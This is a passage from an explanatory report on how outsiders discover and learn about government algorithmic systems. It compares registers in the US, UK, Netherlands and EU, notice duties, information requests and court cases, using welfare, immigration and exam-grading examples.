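| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Back to pilot status, safeguard fields deleted | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation (ICE) | Now listed as in use, since June 2025 | None |
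| Answer Engine (airport security) | Now high-impact | None |

The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment. The changes to the licence plate tool and the traveller app matter because limited pilots and uses below the high-impact threshold are exempt from the safeguards. DHS had said the licence plate tool became operational in September 2025, so calling it a pilot ten months later needs an explanation. Its safeguard fields had read "in-progress", so deleting them removed little information about safeguards, but readers of the new version can no longer see that the work was unfinished.

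The deletion for the traveller app is more puzzling, since CBP had filled in those fields. Officials may have concluded that the app was less risky than they had thought. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said a downgrade needs more explanation than any other change, yet the entry gets shorter. Outsiders could spot the deletions only because the January version was still available.

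ICE had used its translation tool for a year before the inventory listed it as in use. In the previous administration's inventory, DHS said that a tool of this kind, then in development, would not affect people's rights, partly because ICE would not use it alone for vital materials. ICE now uses the tool in immigration interviews, and DHS classes it as high-impact. Bowman called the new entry a good but late disclosure.

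### What the inventories disclosed first

The federal inventory includes planned systems, whereas leaks, lawsuits and complaints mostly concern software that an agency already uses. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*, the Federal Bureau of Prisons disclosed that it is developing a system to predict misconduct by newly admitted inmates, and the Department of Veterans Affairs is working on one to assess the suicide risk of callers to its crisis line. Inmates and callers could not have complained about systems still in development. The health department disclosed that it uses Palantir's software to check grant applications against the president's policies. Unsuccessful applicants would have had little chance of noticing this.

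These appear to be first disclosures, though a reporter may already have known of them. The same is true of California's cannabis image checker and the campus experiment with job applications. The experiment ended in October 2025 and might have left no public trace without this disclosure.

The descriptions are usually a sentence long and seldom exceed a paragraph. They still give outsiders a system's name and the office responsible for it, which many requesters in Britain and Maryland lacked. A journalist could now ask the Bureau of Prisons for the tests of its misconduct model before the bureau uses it to assign anyone to a cell.

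## Registers and notice duties in the UK, the Netherlands and the EU

Laws in California and at the US federal level require agencies to list their systems, but the British and Dutch registers are based only on government policy. The EU has passed a law that will make registration compulsory for high-risk AI and require agencies to tell the people they use it on, but most agencies have until at least December 2027 to comply.

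### What a British record contains

The UK's register consists of records that agencies write to a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), first published in November 2021. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers. The first briefly describes, for general readers, what a tool does and why the agency uses it. The second covers the people responsible for the tool, the supplier, the tool's part in the decision, how to appeal, the model and its data, and the risks the agency has identified. A complete record would give outsiders the second level of disclosure and, because it includes a field for the model's performance, part of the third.

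The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a record for any tool that deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. That includes software that only scores or sorts cases within a wider process. A British department therefore cannot leave a tool out on the ground that its score merely informs an official, an argument a Californian agency could make. The requirement also depends on how a tool is used. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if it digitises an archive, but needs one if it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting more than others'.

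The policy also covers only tools in use or on trial, so DWP did not have to list the four fraud models it was still developing. The US federal inventory would have included them. The policy binds only central government departments and the arm's-length bodies that serve the public, though councils and police forces may contribute voluntarily. Camden Council in London has published a record for software that identifies tenants falling behind on rent, but the councils that bought Xantura's benefit-risk software did not have to list it. The science and technology department (DSIT), which runs the standard, said in its *Response* to an information request in 2024 that it had received two records from police forces.

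Officials decide what to leave out by imagining that someone has made an information request for the full record. They publish what they would release, and they remove any passages they would black out or describe them more vaguely. In the rare case where they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. A reader who finds no record therefore cannot tell whether the department has no such tool, has overlooked one or is keeping it secret.

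The policy recommends filling in a field vaguely rather than leaving it blank, for example by broadly describing the type of data instead of naming the sources. DWP's phrase "claim characteristics", in the record for its advances model, follows that advice. Officials are supposed to use the commercial exemption sparingly, on the grounds that companies selling software for public decisions should accept some openness.

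One advantage of the register over a request is that officials cannot cite the cost limit that defeated Lotz's request, because each tool needs only one record. But Lotz could go to the ICO and a tribunal, while nobody can appeal against a gap in the register, because the standard is not a law and gives the public no rights.

### How the British register filled up

The register was voluntary at first, and agencies largely ignored it. In March 2024 the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* reported that 37 per cent of the government bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI, but two months later the register held about six records.

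The UK government announced in February 2024 that the standard, until then voluntary, would become mandatory for departments. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total reached 125 by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

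It is much harder to say how complete the register is. The Government Digital Service reports that departments met a promise to publish records for all their tools by the end of 2025, and says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use algorithms. But the promise covered only tools that the departments had themselves identified by March 2025, and it left out arm's-length bodies. (DWP published the record for its advances model two weeks before the deadline.)

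The UK government has no central list of its AI tools to check the register against. When an MP asked in January 2026 how many AI tools central government was using, the minister, Ian Murray, replied that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The register can therefore show how many tools departments have disclosed, but not what share of the total that is.

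Murray also said that the government enforces the mandate through funding requests. A team that requests money for a tool within the standard's scope must first commit to publishing a record. This gives the Treasury's side of government some leverage over new purchases, but less over tools that a department paid for years ago or that its own analysts built on existing budgets. Teams also make the commitment before the tool exists, so they could still fail to publish a record later.

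In November 2026 the register's search page, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, displayed 50 tools. About a dozen were chatbots or automated phone assistants, and two were mortgage calculators. Only a few assessed particular people, among them the advances model and the tools that estimate whether someone on probation will reoffend. The chatbots belong there because they deal with the public, but a rising total is weak evidence that the most concerning systems are listed.

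Australia has a similar policy. Since February 2025 most federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI, though agencies that ignore the policy face no penalty. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) searched for these statements six months after the deadline and found 110. They could not find one for 30 other bodies that the policy might cover. The agency in charge counted 92 bodies as bound by the policy and considered all of them compliant. Much of the difference may come from disagreement about who is bound, because nobody had published a list. Of the 110 statements, 19 largely repeated the official instructions, and in five cases the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI at all.

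### The Dutch register

The Dutch register, launched in 2022, is much larger. On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 513 participating organisations and 1,450 descriptions, up from 675 descriptions at the start of 2025. The register is open to municipalities, provinces and national bodies, and covers simple algorithms as well as AI. An entry typically gives the algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses and the role of human staff.

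Participation is voluntary, and the dashboard shows large differences between municipalities. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Utrecht 45 and Rotterdam 28. Eindhoven, one of the country's largest cities, had published six, fewer than half as many as Asten, a municipality of under 20,000 people. Dordrecht, Maastricht and Deventer had joined but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. Asten is unlikely to use more algorithms than Eindhoven, so the numbers mainly reflect how thoroughly each council has looked for algorithms and what it counts as one.

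The Dutch parliament has pressed several times for a fuller algorithm register and asked the government to consider making registration a legal duty. In September 2025 the state secretary for the interior, Eddie van Marum, rejected such a duty for the time being (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). Officials had advised that it would slow registration down and need a costly system of supervision. Van Marum preferred shared standards that auditors could check, and asked the government's internal audit service to test the register's quality and completeness. He conceded in the same letter that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision, which is a reason to pay for supervision with or without a legal duty.

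The few checks made so far suggest large gaps in the Dutch register. In 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national court of audit, surveyed AI in central government and found that agencies had rated 30 of their systems high-risk. It warned that they had an incentive to choose a lower rating, since high-risk systems will have to meet the AI Act's strict requirements. The court probably found that only 5 per cent of all the AI systems in the survey were in the register, though many of them did not need an entry. Members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, cited the figure as 5 per cent of high-risk systems, which cannot be quite right because that would be one and a half systems. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that agencies may leave out experiments that affected nobody and systems whose impact is mainly indirect.

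Better evidence comes from agencies that searched their own offices. RVO, which hands out business subsidies, had four algorithms in the register before it set up a task force. The task force identified 38 and published nine more, ministers told the Tweede Kamer. In June 2025 the tax authority counted 84 "impactful" algorithms, of which it had published 35, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). It rated none high-risk. The benefits office, which took over childcare benefit from the tax authority, was to complete its entries in 2026. The education ministry reported five algorithms to the Tweede Kamer before all its branches had finished counting. One was at DUO, and none of the five was high-risk.

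In a late 2025 letter in the Tweede Kamer's papers, the Dutch government accepted that agencies may also leave algorithms that select people for checks out of the register, or omit some of the risk indicators, if fraudsters could exploit the information. Agencies must be able to justify the omission, but the letter does not specify to whom. Published entries can also be unreliable, as with Rotterdam's claim that its welfare model did not use age.

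The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the new cabinet in early 2026 to invest in the register. It noted that smaller organisations fall behind more often because, once they start using new technology, they have little capacity left to control it.

### The EU's database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act replaces voluntary registration with a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. A system is generally high-risk if its purpose is listed in the act's Annex III. The list includes assessing whether people qualify for public benefits, granting, reducing, stopping or reclaiming those benefits, and many uses in policing, asylum and border control.

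Before a public authority starts using a listed system, it must register the use in a publicly searchable EU database. The system's developer must register it separately, and the authority may not use the system until the developer has done so. The authority must also assess the effect on fundamental rights: who will be affected, how often it will use the system, what harm could result, who will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong. Summaries of this assessment and of any data protection impact assessment go into the database. Requesters in Britain spent years obtaining such documents from DWP, so even a summary would be useful.

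The act also limits the excuses for not registering a system. A developer may declare that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares a decision, but must still enter that claim in the database. The European Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but the Parliament and the member states kept it. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exception. A model that scores claimants by their personal circumstances profiles them, so an authority could not use the argument US agencies have used, that the score is not a "principal basis" for the decision.

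The EU database lists systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the Commission and national supervisors can see, and those entries leave out the summaries of impact assessments. If the UK were still in the EU, the Home Office's visa and marriage tools would not appear in the public part of the database.

The act also covers only AI, so it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. DUO's formula, with its hand-picked points and multipliers, would probably not count as AI, although it did as much damage as many machine-learning models. The Dutch register is more useful for such systems because it also covers simple formulas.

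An agency that uses a model to detect benefit fraud might argue that choosing whom to investigate is different from assessing whether they qualify for the benefit. That argument is weak when the purpose of the investigation is to decide whether to stop or reclaim the benefit, but a court may have to settle the question.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use before the rules take effect, unless they significantly change the design before then. A welfare agency that bought a model in 2019 could therefore run it for 11 years without having to enter it in the database.

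### The duty to tell people

The AI Act also introduces a notice duty. An organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people must tell those people that it is using one, even if the system only assists an official, as nearly all the welfare systems in the Dutch, Danish and British cases do. For police uses, the weaker notice rules of the EU's law-enforcement data directive apply instead.

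People can also demand an explanation of a decision based on such a system's output if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must describe the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions. Both duties take effect on the same dates as the rest of the high-risk rules.

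### What data protection law already requires

People in the EU need not wait until 2027 for some of these rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes on its own if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". But agencies routinely answer that an official takes the final decision, and if that is right, these particular rules do not apply.

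The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman in Germany a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency told her the score and the general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the woman could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not be the one deciding and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

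Like the bank and the Dutch staff who checked childcare claims, welfare officials often have a score in front of them when they make a decision. If they nearly always follow it, their agency could struggle to argue that the software decides nothing. It would also matter whether being investigated, rather than losing a benefit, is a serious enough effect, which the judgment does not settle because it concerned a loan. Proving that officials nearly always follow a score also requires figures on how often they overrule it, and agencies seldom publish those.

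An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this duty, but it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The reporters who examined Rotterdam's model made this kind of comparison on a larger scale, changing one detail at a time.

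The court also ruled that a company relying on trade secrets must show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. But the GDPR lets countries restrict these rights by law to protect the detection of crime or the state's financial interests, including social security, so a fraud department has a defence that a credit agency lacks.

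British law has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of the restriction, and organisations may now let a computer make significant decisions in most cases that do not involve sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment, ask for a human to step in and contest the result. These safeguards apply only where there was no "meaningful human involvement". DWP and the Home Office say that staff take the decisions in their systems, so by their account the safeguards do not cover a person whose advance request DWP's model flagged or a couple whose marriage notice the Home Office's system rated red. British courts are also not bound by the SCHUFA ruling.

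In November 2025 an MP asked how public bodies could explain AI-driven decisions to citizens if a private company owned the model. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the minister, Murray, pointed to the transparency standard. That did not answer the question, because a register describes a system and cannot explain what happened in one person's case.

### One claimant's letter

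Suppose Aldermouth, the invented town that scores every housing benefit claim, were in an EU country, its scores came from a machine-learning model, and all of the AI Act's duties applied. The woman who has to bring three months of bank statements scored 83, and the council writes to everyone who scores above 75.

A claimant who searched the database could learn that the council uses software to assess claims, but not whether the software had anything to do with the letter she received, which might have come from a neighbour's tip or a random check. She learns of that connection from the notice, which she receives without having to suspect anything. Her neighbour, who got no letter, also receives a notice because the council scored her claim too.

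After receiving the notice, the woman asks for her data and an explanation. She learns that a change of address and two late forms raised her score, and that without the late forms it would have been 71. One of the forms was actually on time, but the council had entered the wrong date. She can now correct an error that a register, a fairness analysis or a journalist would not have revealed.

| What she wants to know | Register entry | Notice | Explanation and access to her data |
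|---|---|---|---|
| Does the council score claims? | Yes, if she looks | Yes | Yes |
| Did it score hers? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which of her details counted? | Only a general list | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Would correcting one have helped? | No | No | It should |
| Does the software flag single parents more often? | Only if the council includes its test results | No | No |

A notice cannot replace a register, because a claimant's own file contains nothing about other claimants. Finding out how an algorithm treats them means comparing many people, and a researcher cannot collect thousands of private letters.

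The law might help her less than this example suggests. The letter might give only a generic notice that the council "may use automated tools". The council might refuse to give her the score, citing fraud prevention. The system might also be one of those that can stay out of the database until 2030.

### France's older duty

France introduced a notice duty in a 2016 digital law. An authority that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm must say so in the decision. On request, it must also explain how much the algorithm contributed, which data it used, and the parameters and weights applied to that person's case. The duty covers simple formulas as well as AI. Larger authorities must also publish the rules of their main algorithms online, and French access law treats source code as an administrative document that anyone can request.

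The French law also has an exception for the detection of offences, and welfare agencies use it. The family benefits agency scores millions of households to decide which ones to check. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two old versions of the agency's model through information requests. It published the code in 2023 and showed that low income and unemployment raised a household's score. The agency withheld the version then in use, arguing that people could use it to evade controls.

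## What each channel finds, how late, and what it misses

The claimant in Aldermouth gets a notice because the law requires one. In most real cases, somebody outside the agency first had to find the system or work out what it did. The table compares 14 systems, and its times end at the first account that drew wide attention, so the mention of a risk profile in the notes to the Dutch student-grant law does not count.

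| System | Who brought it to light | Time from first use to public knowledge | Highest level of disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam welfare model | Vendor advertised it; city auditors, then reporters, examined it | Known early, but 4 years to the first critical review | 4, and 5 for some claimants | City stopped using it after the auditors' report |
| SyRI | The law that created it | None | 2 | Court struck down the law |
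| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city, when reporters asked | Reporters had the documents before the live pilot | 3 | City shelved it after the pilot |
| Dutch childcare risk model | Reporters, then the data protection regulator | 7 years | 2 | Regulator fined the tax authority |
| DUO student-grant formula | Lawyers' case files, counted by reporters | 11 years | 4 | Minister stopped it; DUO is repaying students |
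| Danish benefit models | Think tank, human rights institute, reporters | Unclear | Part of 3 | Nothing known |
| Universal Credit advances model | The department's accounts and the state auditor | 2 months | 3 | Department promised to retrain it |
| UK visa streaming tool | Borders inspector, then campaigners | 4 years | 2 | Home Office withdrew it after a legal claim |
| UK sham-marriage tool | A charity's information request | Almost 6 years | Part of 3 | Still in use |
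| IPIC | A campaign group's information requests | 4 to 5 years | 2 | Complaint to the regulator |
| Arkansas care formula | Recipients and their lawyers | 4 months | 5 | Judge barred it; state replaced it |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Claimants and lawyers, then auditors | About 2 years | 3 | Refunds and a settlement |
| Medicare's WISeR | The agency, then a requester who sued | None | Part of 3 | Trial continues |
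| Mobile Fortify | Leaked emails | Under 2 months | 2 | Department listed it 7 months later |

The delays depend largely on what the software does to people. The Arkansas formula cut care that people already had, and they noticed at once. The childcare model, DUO's formula, the marriage tool and IPIC, which select people for checks or recommend a step to an official, went unnoticed for four to 11 years.

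Agencies' own publications and leaks were the quickest way for the public to learn that a system existed. Information requests work well for the second level, a system's purpose and data, because agencies usually have documents describing both. Requests can also produce test results, but only if somebody has run the tests. The error rates for MiDAS and Smart Check came from the agencies' own calculations, and the breakdown of DUO's selections needed data from the national statistics office. *Data Deserts* (LoMonte, 2026) similarly argues that the public often lacks answers about American agencies in general because the government never collected the information.

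Outsiders seldom reached the model. Lawyers in Arkansas got it through a lawsuit, and reporters in Rotterdam got it after nearly two years of pressure. The Dutch public learned the weights DUO used from reviews that followed the press reports. A person's score is available only to them or their lawyer.

More disclosure did not reliably lead to more change. SyRI and the visa tool ended when outsiders had reached only the second level. The advances model is still in use, even though DWP has published how unevenly it flags people by age and nationality. Agencies that gave up a system under outside pressure had usually been forced to by a lawsuit, a minister or an auditor, and no system in the table ended because of an information request alone.

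### Do requests find systems or explain them?

Information requests were the first public source for two of the 14 systems, the marriage tool and IPIC. In at least five other cases (Rotterdam, Smart Check, the Danish models, the advances model and WISeR), they added detail about systems outsiders already knew about. That fits the view that requests are more useful for learning about known systems than for finding unknown ones, but 14 hand-picked cases are weak evidence.

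A larger count comes from the Public Law Project, a charity that keeps its own list of British government algorithms, the Tracking Automated Government (TAG) register. The register opened with 41 tools and had 55 by October 2023, according to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). Stuart's *Updated PLP resource on government’s use of automatic decision making*, a post on the welfare advisers' website rightsnet, reports the charity's claim that 83.6 per cent of the tools (46 of 55) were "only uncovered or more fully understood" through information requests. This figure combines tools that requests uncovered with tools they only helped explain, so it doesn't show how many they uncovered. It does show that requests added to what outsiders know about most of the listed tools. Even so, the charity rated 38 of the 55 as having low transparency and only one as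 high.

Requests about a known system sometimes reveal an unknown one. In February 2023, in response to a request about the unit that runs its newer fraud models, DWP released an assessment of one of them. The state auditor first mentioned the new models five months later. Sending the same request to several agencies also helps. Hurfurt told the mySociety audience that he had asked a few dozen councils for documents on Xantura's benefit-risk software. Each sent slightly different ones, and together they gave him a more detailed account than any single council had released.

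Someone filing a public records request needs some lead, such as the name of a unit, a vendor or a budget line, but does not need to know about the algorithm itself.

### When people can notice an algorithm

England's 2020 exam grades show how quickly affected people can act when they can see everything. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, its algorithm then ignored the estimates and gave the school a spread of grades based on its past results, assigned in rank order. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could therefore lose a top grade because nobody there had earned one before. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, and private schools had more of these classes. *Designing transparency for government AI* notes that the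 algorithm favoured private school pupils.

Ofqual had consulted on its approach in the spring and published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, 13 August. That morning every A-level pupil in England got their grades, and nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. On 17 August the government dropped the algorithm and gave pupils their teachers' estimates where these were higher.

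Publication alone did not bring this about, since few pupils can have read the report. But pupils could compare their own results with what their teachers had expected, and those who were disappointed all found out on the same day. Because Ofqual had announced the algorithm, nobody had to prove that it existed before arguing about it.

When DWP's fraud model for advances flags people, they may wait an extra day for their money, but they have no earlier score to compare theirs with and don't know who else had to wait.

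Most of the other cases, such as DUO's home visits and MiDAS's fraud findings, fall between these two. Affected people can detect an algorithm on their own when it changes something they can see and they have a baseline for comparison. Otherwise, someone has to collect their cases.

Lawyers can also look for indirect signs of automation. Leslie, writing for barristers about the Public Law Project's methods, suggests watching for decisions that arrive unusually fast, or in numbers the staff could not have handled. Suppose an office of 20 caseworkers, each working 37 hours a week, decides 30,000 applications in a week. They would have about a minute and a half per application, so software is probably doing most of the work. Leslie also advises looking in staff guidance and inspectors' reports for phrases such as "decision support", or for cases that have been "flagged" without any mention of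 who flagged them. If the client agrees, a subject access request can then confirm the suspicion.

Councils that used the benefit-risk software avoided having to tell applicants about it by arguing that a human took part in each decision. According to Hurfurt, however, staff could never lower a score and could raise one only in very rare circumstances.

### The systems nobody has found

The table can include only detected systems, so it understates the delays. Suppose agencies started using ten tools in 2016. Five were detected after two years and two after eight, while three were still hidden in 2026. The average delay for the seven known tools is 3.7 years. Counting the hidden three at ten years each raises the average to 5.6 years, and it will keep rising until somebody finds them.

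The missing systems probably also differ from the known ones. A system is less likely to be in the table if it does little visible harm, harms people who rarely see a lawyer, or operates in a country where officials can ignore a records request. Every case here comes from a rich democracy with a working access law. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18 per cent of countries require their governments to disclose algorithmic systems.

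Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution can be applied to algorithms. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Now suppose a government register lists 100 tools and outsiders list 60, of which 15 are on both lists. The register contains 15 of the outsiders' 60, or a quarter. If it contains a quarter of all tools too, the total is

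100 × 60 / 15 = 400

The two lists together name 145 different tools, so about 255 would be on neither. Even if the method's assumptions held perfectly, chance would leave a range of roughly 240 to 530 for the total number of tools.

The main assumption is that being on one list does not affect a tool's chance of being on the other. This fails whenever outsiders get their leads from official documents. Suppose they investigate 20 more tools from the register and add them to their list. They now list 80 tools, 35 of which are on both lists, and the formula gives 100 × 80 / 35, or about 229. The estimate has fallen by more than 40 per cent, although the number of tools in use has not changed. Requesters in Britain mostly took their leads from DWP's accounts and auditors' reports, so an estimate that relied on their findings would probably be too low.

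The estimate can also be too high if agencies register harmless tools while outsiders look for risk scores, because the overlap will then be small. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontentious municipal uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

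Both errors affect a comparison of the TAG register with the UK's official one. In 2025 the TAG register had 55 tools, and in May of that year the official register had 59 records. No count of the tools on both seems to have been published. The formula would give a total of about 325 tools if ten were on both, and about 160 if 20 were. Neither total would mean much, because the official register includes many harmless tools, while the TAG register includes tools that the official rules exempt. These exempt tools include ones used by police forces and councils and, by August 2024, the four fraud models that DWP was still developing.

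When Public Law Project's TAG register opened with 41 tools, the official register explained six tools in current use. Even if all six were among the 41, at least 35 had no official record. By the time the TAG register had grown to 55 tools, the official one had seven, and neither the Home Office nor DWP had ever submitted a record, according to the charity's *Ministers urged to amend Data Bill and make Government AI transparent*.

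A usable estimate would need two lists from the same month that cover the same kind of tool in the same kind of agency. Outsiders would also have to record how they found each tool, so that a researcher could drop those that came from official leads. A search inside the agency, like the one at the Dutch business agency RVO, is better.

### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

Agencies' most common objection is that disclosure would help people game the system. Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* guidance lists "gaming" among the reasons to withhold details from the official register. DWP used the argument even for test results. In 2024 it left its fairness analysis of the advances model out of its annual report, saying publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", as quoted by Public Law Project. A year later it published much fuller figures,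 so it evidently no longer thought the risk was enough to justify withholding them.

The objection is weak at the first level because fraudsters can't avoid a model that scores every request. The tribunal in Hurfurt's case compared them with thieves who avoid streets with cameras, but those thieves can choose another street. Knowing that the model exists might even deter some people.

At the second level, much depends on whether a claimant can change a factor and whether the agency checks it, as Sinclair argued. Test results are mostly harmless, but campaigners tend to overlook one exception. In DWP's figures, the model flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as people who did not, so a fraudster could try reporting one to avoid being flagged. But staff can ask for medical evidence, and the figures don't show whether reporting an illness lowers the score or is only correlated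 with something that does.

The objection is strongest against releasing a working copy of a model, because a gang could enter invented claimants until one got a low score. But outsiders can test a model without having a copy, as when Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests on its own computers. Currie told the mySociety audience that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores families for the risk of child abuse, had made its underlying data available to researchers. She called the county's openness a gold standard.

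The more a model saves, the more an agency could lose if people learned to game it. DWP's advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years. If disclosure had made it useless, the department would have lost at most about £1.7 million a year, unless fraudsters had also learned something that helped them past other controls. The case for secrecy would be much stronger for a model that saved hundreds of millions. Agencies seldom publish the savings, so outsiders usually can't estimate the potential loss when an agency refuses to disclose a model.

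DWP could also measure gaming instead of predicting it, because it already compares the model's results with those of a random sample. If it published the list of factors and the model's advantage over the sample then shrank while other controls stayed the same, that would be evidence that fraudsters were adapting.

### Do requests burden agencies, and could registers replace them?

Requests take up officials' time, but British law caps it. If each of the 51 requests to DWP that Currie and Spring studied had used up the £600 limit, the total would have been £30,600 over almost seven years. The true cost could be higher, because the limit excludes the time officials spend weighing exemptions and blacking out passages, and complaints and tribunal hearings add further costs. DWP added to the burden by keeping no record of what it had already released. Currie and Spring recommend publishing all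 such documents in one place, which would also end the unfair practice of giving them only to people who complain.

The stronger argument against requests is that a complete register would make them unnecessary. A register can show which tools an agency uses, so the public doesn't have to guess. It may also improve agencies from within. Peljto and colleagues cite a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether an algorithm was justified and what its legal basis was. She called this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". But more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights. Oversight bodies and campaigners also told her that the entries were of limited use to them.

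Requests are also one way to check the official register. In early 2025 a requester asked DWP for a list of all the AI tools it planned to put on the register, and for any assessment of why it had not yet complied. DWP refused to release the list, relying on the exemption for information that an authority intends to publish later. In September the ICO rejected this argument and gave DWP 30 days to disclose the list, apart from the few tools it had already published (ICO, 2025). The case shows that an authority can use its promise to publish as a reason to refuse a request, a risk that supporters of registers rarely mention.

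Compulsory registers have gaps too. According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, the Home Office's two generative AI tools for asylum cases were missing from the official register, although one had been in full use since July 2025 and the other since April 2026. The department also refused to disclose the instructions it gives one of them. Registers don't normally include such instructions, so a request would still be necessary even if both tools were registered.

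### How the channels feed one another, and who pays

The best results came when one channel supplied what another lacked. At DWP, the state auditor's report prompted records requests, and a requester's copy of the fairness analysis gave the press a story. Pressure from MPs and campaigners then led to the release of the full figures. In Rotterdam, claimants obtained scores that reporters could not have requested. In the DUO case, reporters added up the cases that DUO's lawyers had handled separately.

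Sometimes lawyers learn of a system before they find anyone it may have affected. The Public Law Project was preparing a possible lawsuit over DWP's software on behalf of the charity Work Rights Centre. It knew of the model from official reports, but to find people the model might have affected, it had to appeal to benefit claimants whose advances had been delayed or whose payments had been suspended. A duty to notify affected people would have made that search much easier. *Around the world in AI regulation* (Leslie, 2024) proposes a British law that would combine a compulsory register with notice to affected people, and point them to the register whenever they deal with an automated system. A claimant who received a notice could then read the system's description in the register and contact a lawyer or journalist already looking into it.

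The burden of finding problems falls very unevenly. Taxpayers fund auditors, regulators and registers. Sending a records request is cheap, but following it up takes unpaid or donated time. Reporters' employers and donors paid for the work on Rotterdam. Lawyers in Idaho and Arkansas carried the expense of their cases for years without knowing whether they would win. Affected people bear the burden first and most heavily, because their evidence is a lost benefit or a false accusation. Legislators who leave discovery to lawsuits are in effect relying on people being harmed in these ways.

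Outsiders' knowledge also goes out of date, so keeping it current takes continued funding. Legal Action Group describes how information about officials' manual review, which had been hard to obtain, became out of date when the procedure changed. The TAG register may have the same problem. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, it listed 55 tools in both October 2023 and 2025, although the government was adopting more AI throughout. The foundation is now funding the Public Law Project to study what information people need before they can take an automated decision to court.
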